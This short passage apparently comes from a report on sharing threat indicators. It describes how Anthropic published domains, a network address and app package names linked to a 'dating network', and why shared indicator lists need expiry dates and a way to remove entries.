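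Some kinds of information are safer to share than others. For the dating network, Anthropic published website domains, a network address and app package names, which other companies can look up in their own logs. A match gives them a reason to investigate, and they can wait for evidence from their own service before suspending anyone. Network addresses can later pass to innocent customers, so shared lists need expiry dates and a way to remove entries.
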